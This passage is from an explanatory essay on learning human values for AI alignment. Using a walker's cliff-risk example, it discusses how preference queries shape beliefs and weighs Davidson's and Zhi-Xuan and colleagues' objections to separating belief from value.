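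An experiment can supply some of the missing information. Suppose a developer randomly shows walkers either a photograph of the drop or a plain map, and the photograph group switches at 30 minutes while the map group switches at 20. Random assignment makes the groups' values alike on average, so if the photograph changes only beliefs, the photograph group's perceived risk must be 1.5 times the map group's. But the map may create beliefs too, and the developer still needs to know at least one group's perceived risk to calculate $C$.

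It may be easier to choose queries whose effects cancel, such as pairs with the same ending, than to model every effect. Developers could also train people to answer according to the learner's preference model, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did. That training would itself shape people's beliefs, so someone would have to check its effects too. Modelling a query's effect makes sense where developers can measure it, but guessing the effect could do more harm than leaving it out.

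### Whether there are belief-free values to recover

All these calculations assume that the walker has a $C$ of 100, that it exists independently of their beliefs, and that a good enough method could recover it. There are philosophical reasons to doubt this.

The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that we can't work out separately what someone believes, what they want and what their words mean. Suppose a walker says that the cliff is dangerous. They may mean that people often fall, which is about $p$, or that a fall would be terrible, which is about $C$. We can't tell which unless we know how they use the word "dangerous", and we can't learn that without some idea of what they believe and want. So a learner can't treat a stated belief as an independent measurement and divide by it.

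No query can describe the complete states of the world that Hausman discusses, so every answer a developer can collect depends to some extent on belief.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) traces the mixture to the concepts people use to evaluate things. Philosophers call concepts such as health, beauty and humour "thick" because they both describe and evaluate. To judge whether an action was helpful, for example, someone has to estimate what the other person was trying to do and then decide whether the action contributed to it. Without any beliefs about the other person's goals, they could not judge helpfulness at all. Similarly, to judge whether a research paper is novel, they have to know what the field has already established.

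Like Slovic, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that people construct their preferences. They propose modelling a decision in three stages. A person evaluates the options by several standards, weighs the standards against each other where possible, and then decides. Sometimes the weighing fails. Someone may have to choose between a democratic country where they risk severe poverty and a secure life in a country without political freedom, and find that neither option is better but that they aren't equally good either. If a query forces them to pick one, the learner will record a preference they didn't have.

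*Constructive Alignment* (2026) goes further and takes as an axiom that people construct preferences through interaction. It argues that lasting changes in what people pay attention to could plausibly change what they come to want. A query might then change $C$ as well as $p$. Suppose the comparison raises the walker's perceived risk to 0.3 and makes them mind a fall more, so $C$ rises from 100 to 120. They switch at 36 minutes, and a learner given the risk they acted on divides 36 by 0.3 to get 120. This estimate accounts correctly for their beliefs, but the developer still has to decide whether 100 or 120 represents what the walker really wants.

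These arguments are strong objections to the idea that a learner could remove every belief and be left with pure values, but weaker objections to correcting a particular mistake. The walker's $C$ may depend on a belief about the height of the cliff, but a developer can still correct the walker's estimate of how often people fall. The belief about height does little harm as long as the system uses that $C$ only for drops of about the same height.

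Davidson thought that interpreters work out beliefs, desires and meanings together, by assuming that a person is mostly rational and mostly right about the world (the "principle of charity"). He did not conclude that belief and desire are the same, or that nobody can tell them apart. The principle is the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann think a learner needs. It would rule out many strange combinations of belief and value, but it might not settle whether a particular walker's $C$ is 100 or 120.

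Davidson later described an experiment he had run in which people chose repeatedly between the same options over several sessions, without learning any results in between. Their choices became more consistent over time, so choosing alone had changed how they chose. But when he took the option each person picked most often in each pair as their real preference, almost all the inconsistencies disappeared. This suggests that people had fairly stable preferences from the start, at least among those options. Those preferences could still have depended on false beliefs, since a stable misconception would also produce consistent choices.

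Judgements that use thick concepts can also be corrected. A labeller may call a reply helpful because they misunderstood the user's request. If they learn what the user meant, they can withdraw the judgement without changing what they count as helpful. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves favour models of human reasoning that connect a person's preferences with how they would act if more thoughtful and better informed. This is close to the aim of belief-correction.

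They conclude, however, that AI systems should follow standards suited to their roles, such as what makes a good assistant, and that the people affected should agree on those standards. This would avoid treating every answer as evidence of a deep preference. But someone would still have to judge whether a system had met the standard, and that judgement would depend on their beliefs about what the system had done and what would happen as a result. When a reviewer compares two replies to decide which one a better assistant would write, the second reply can still change what they believe about the first.
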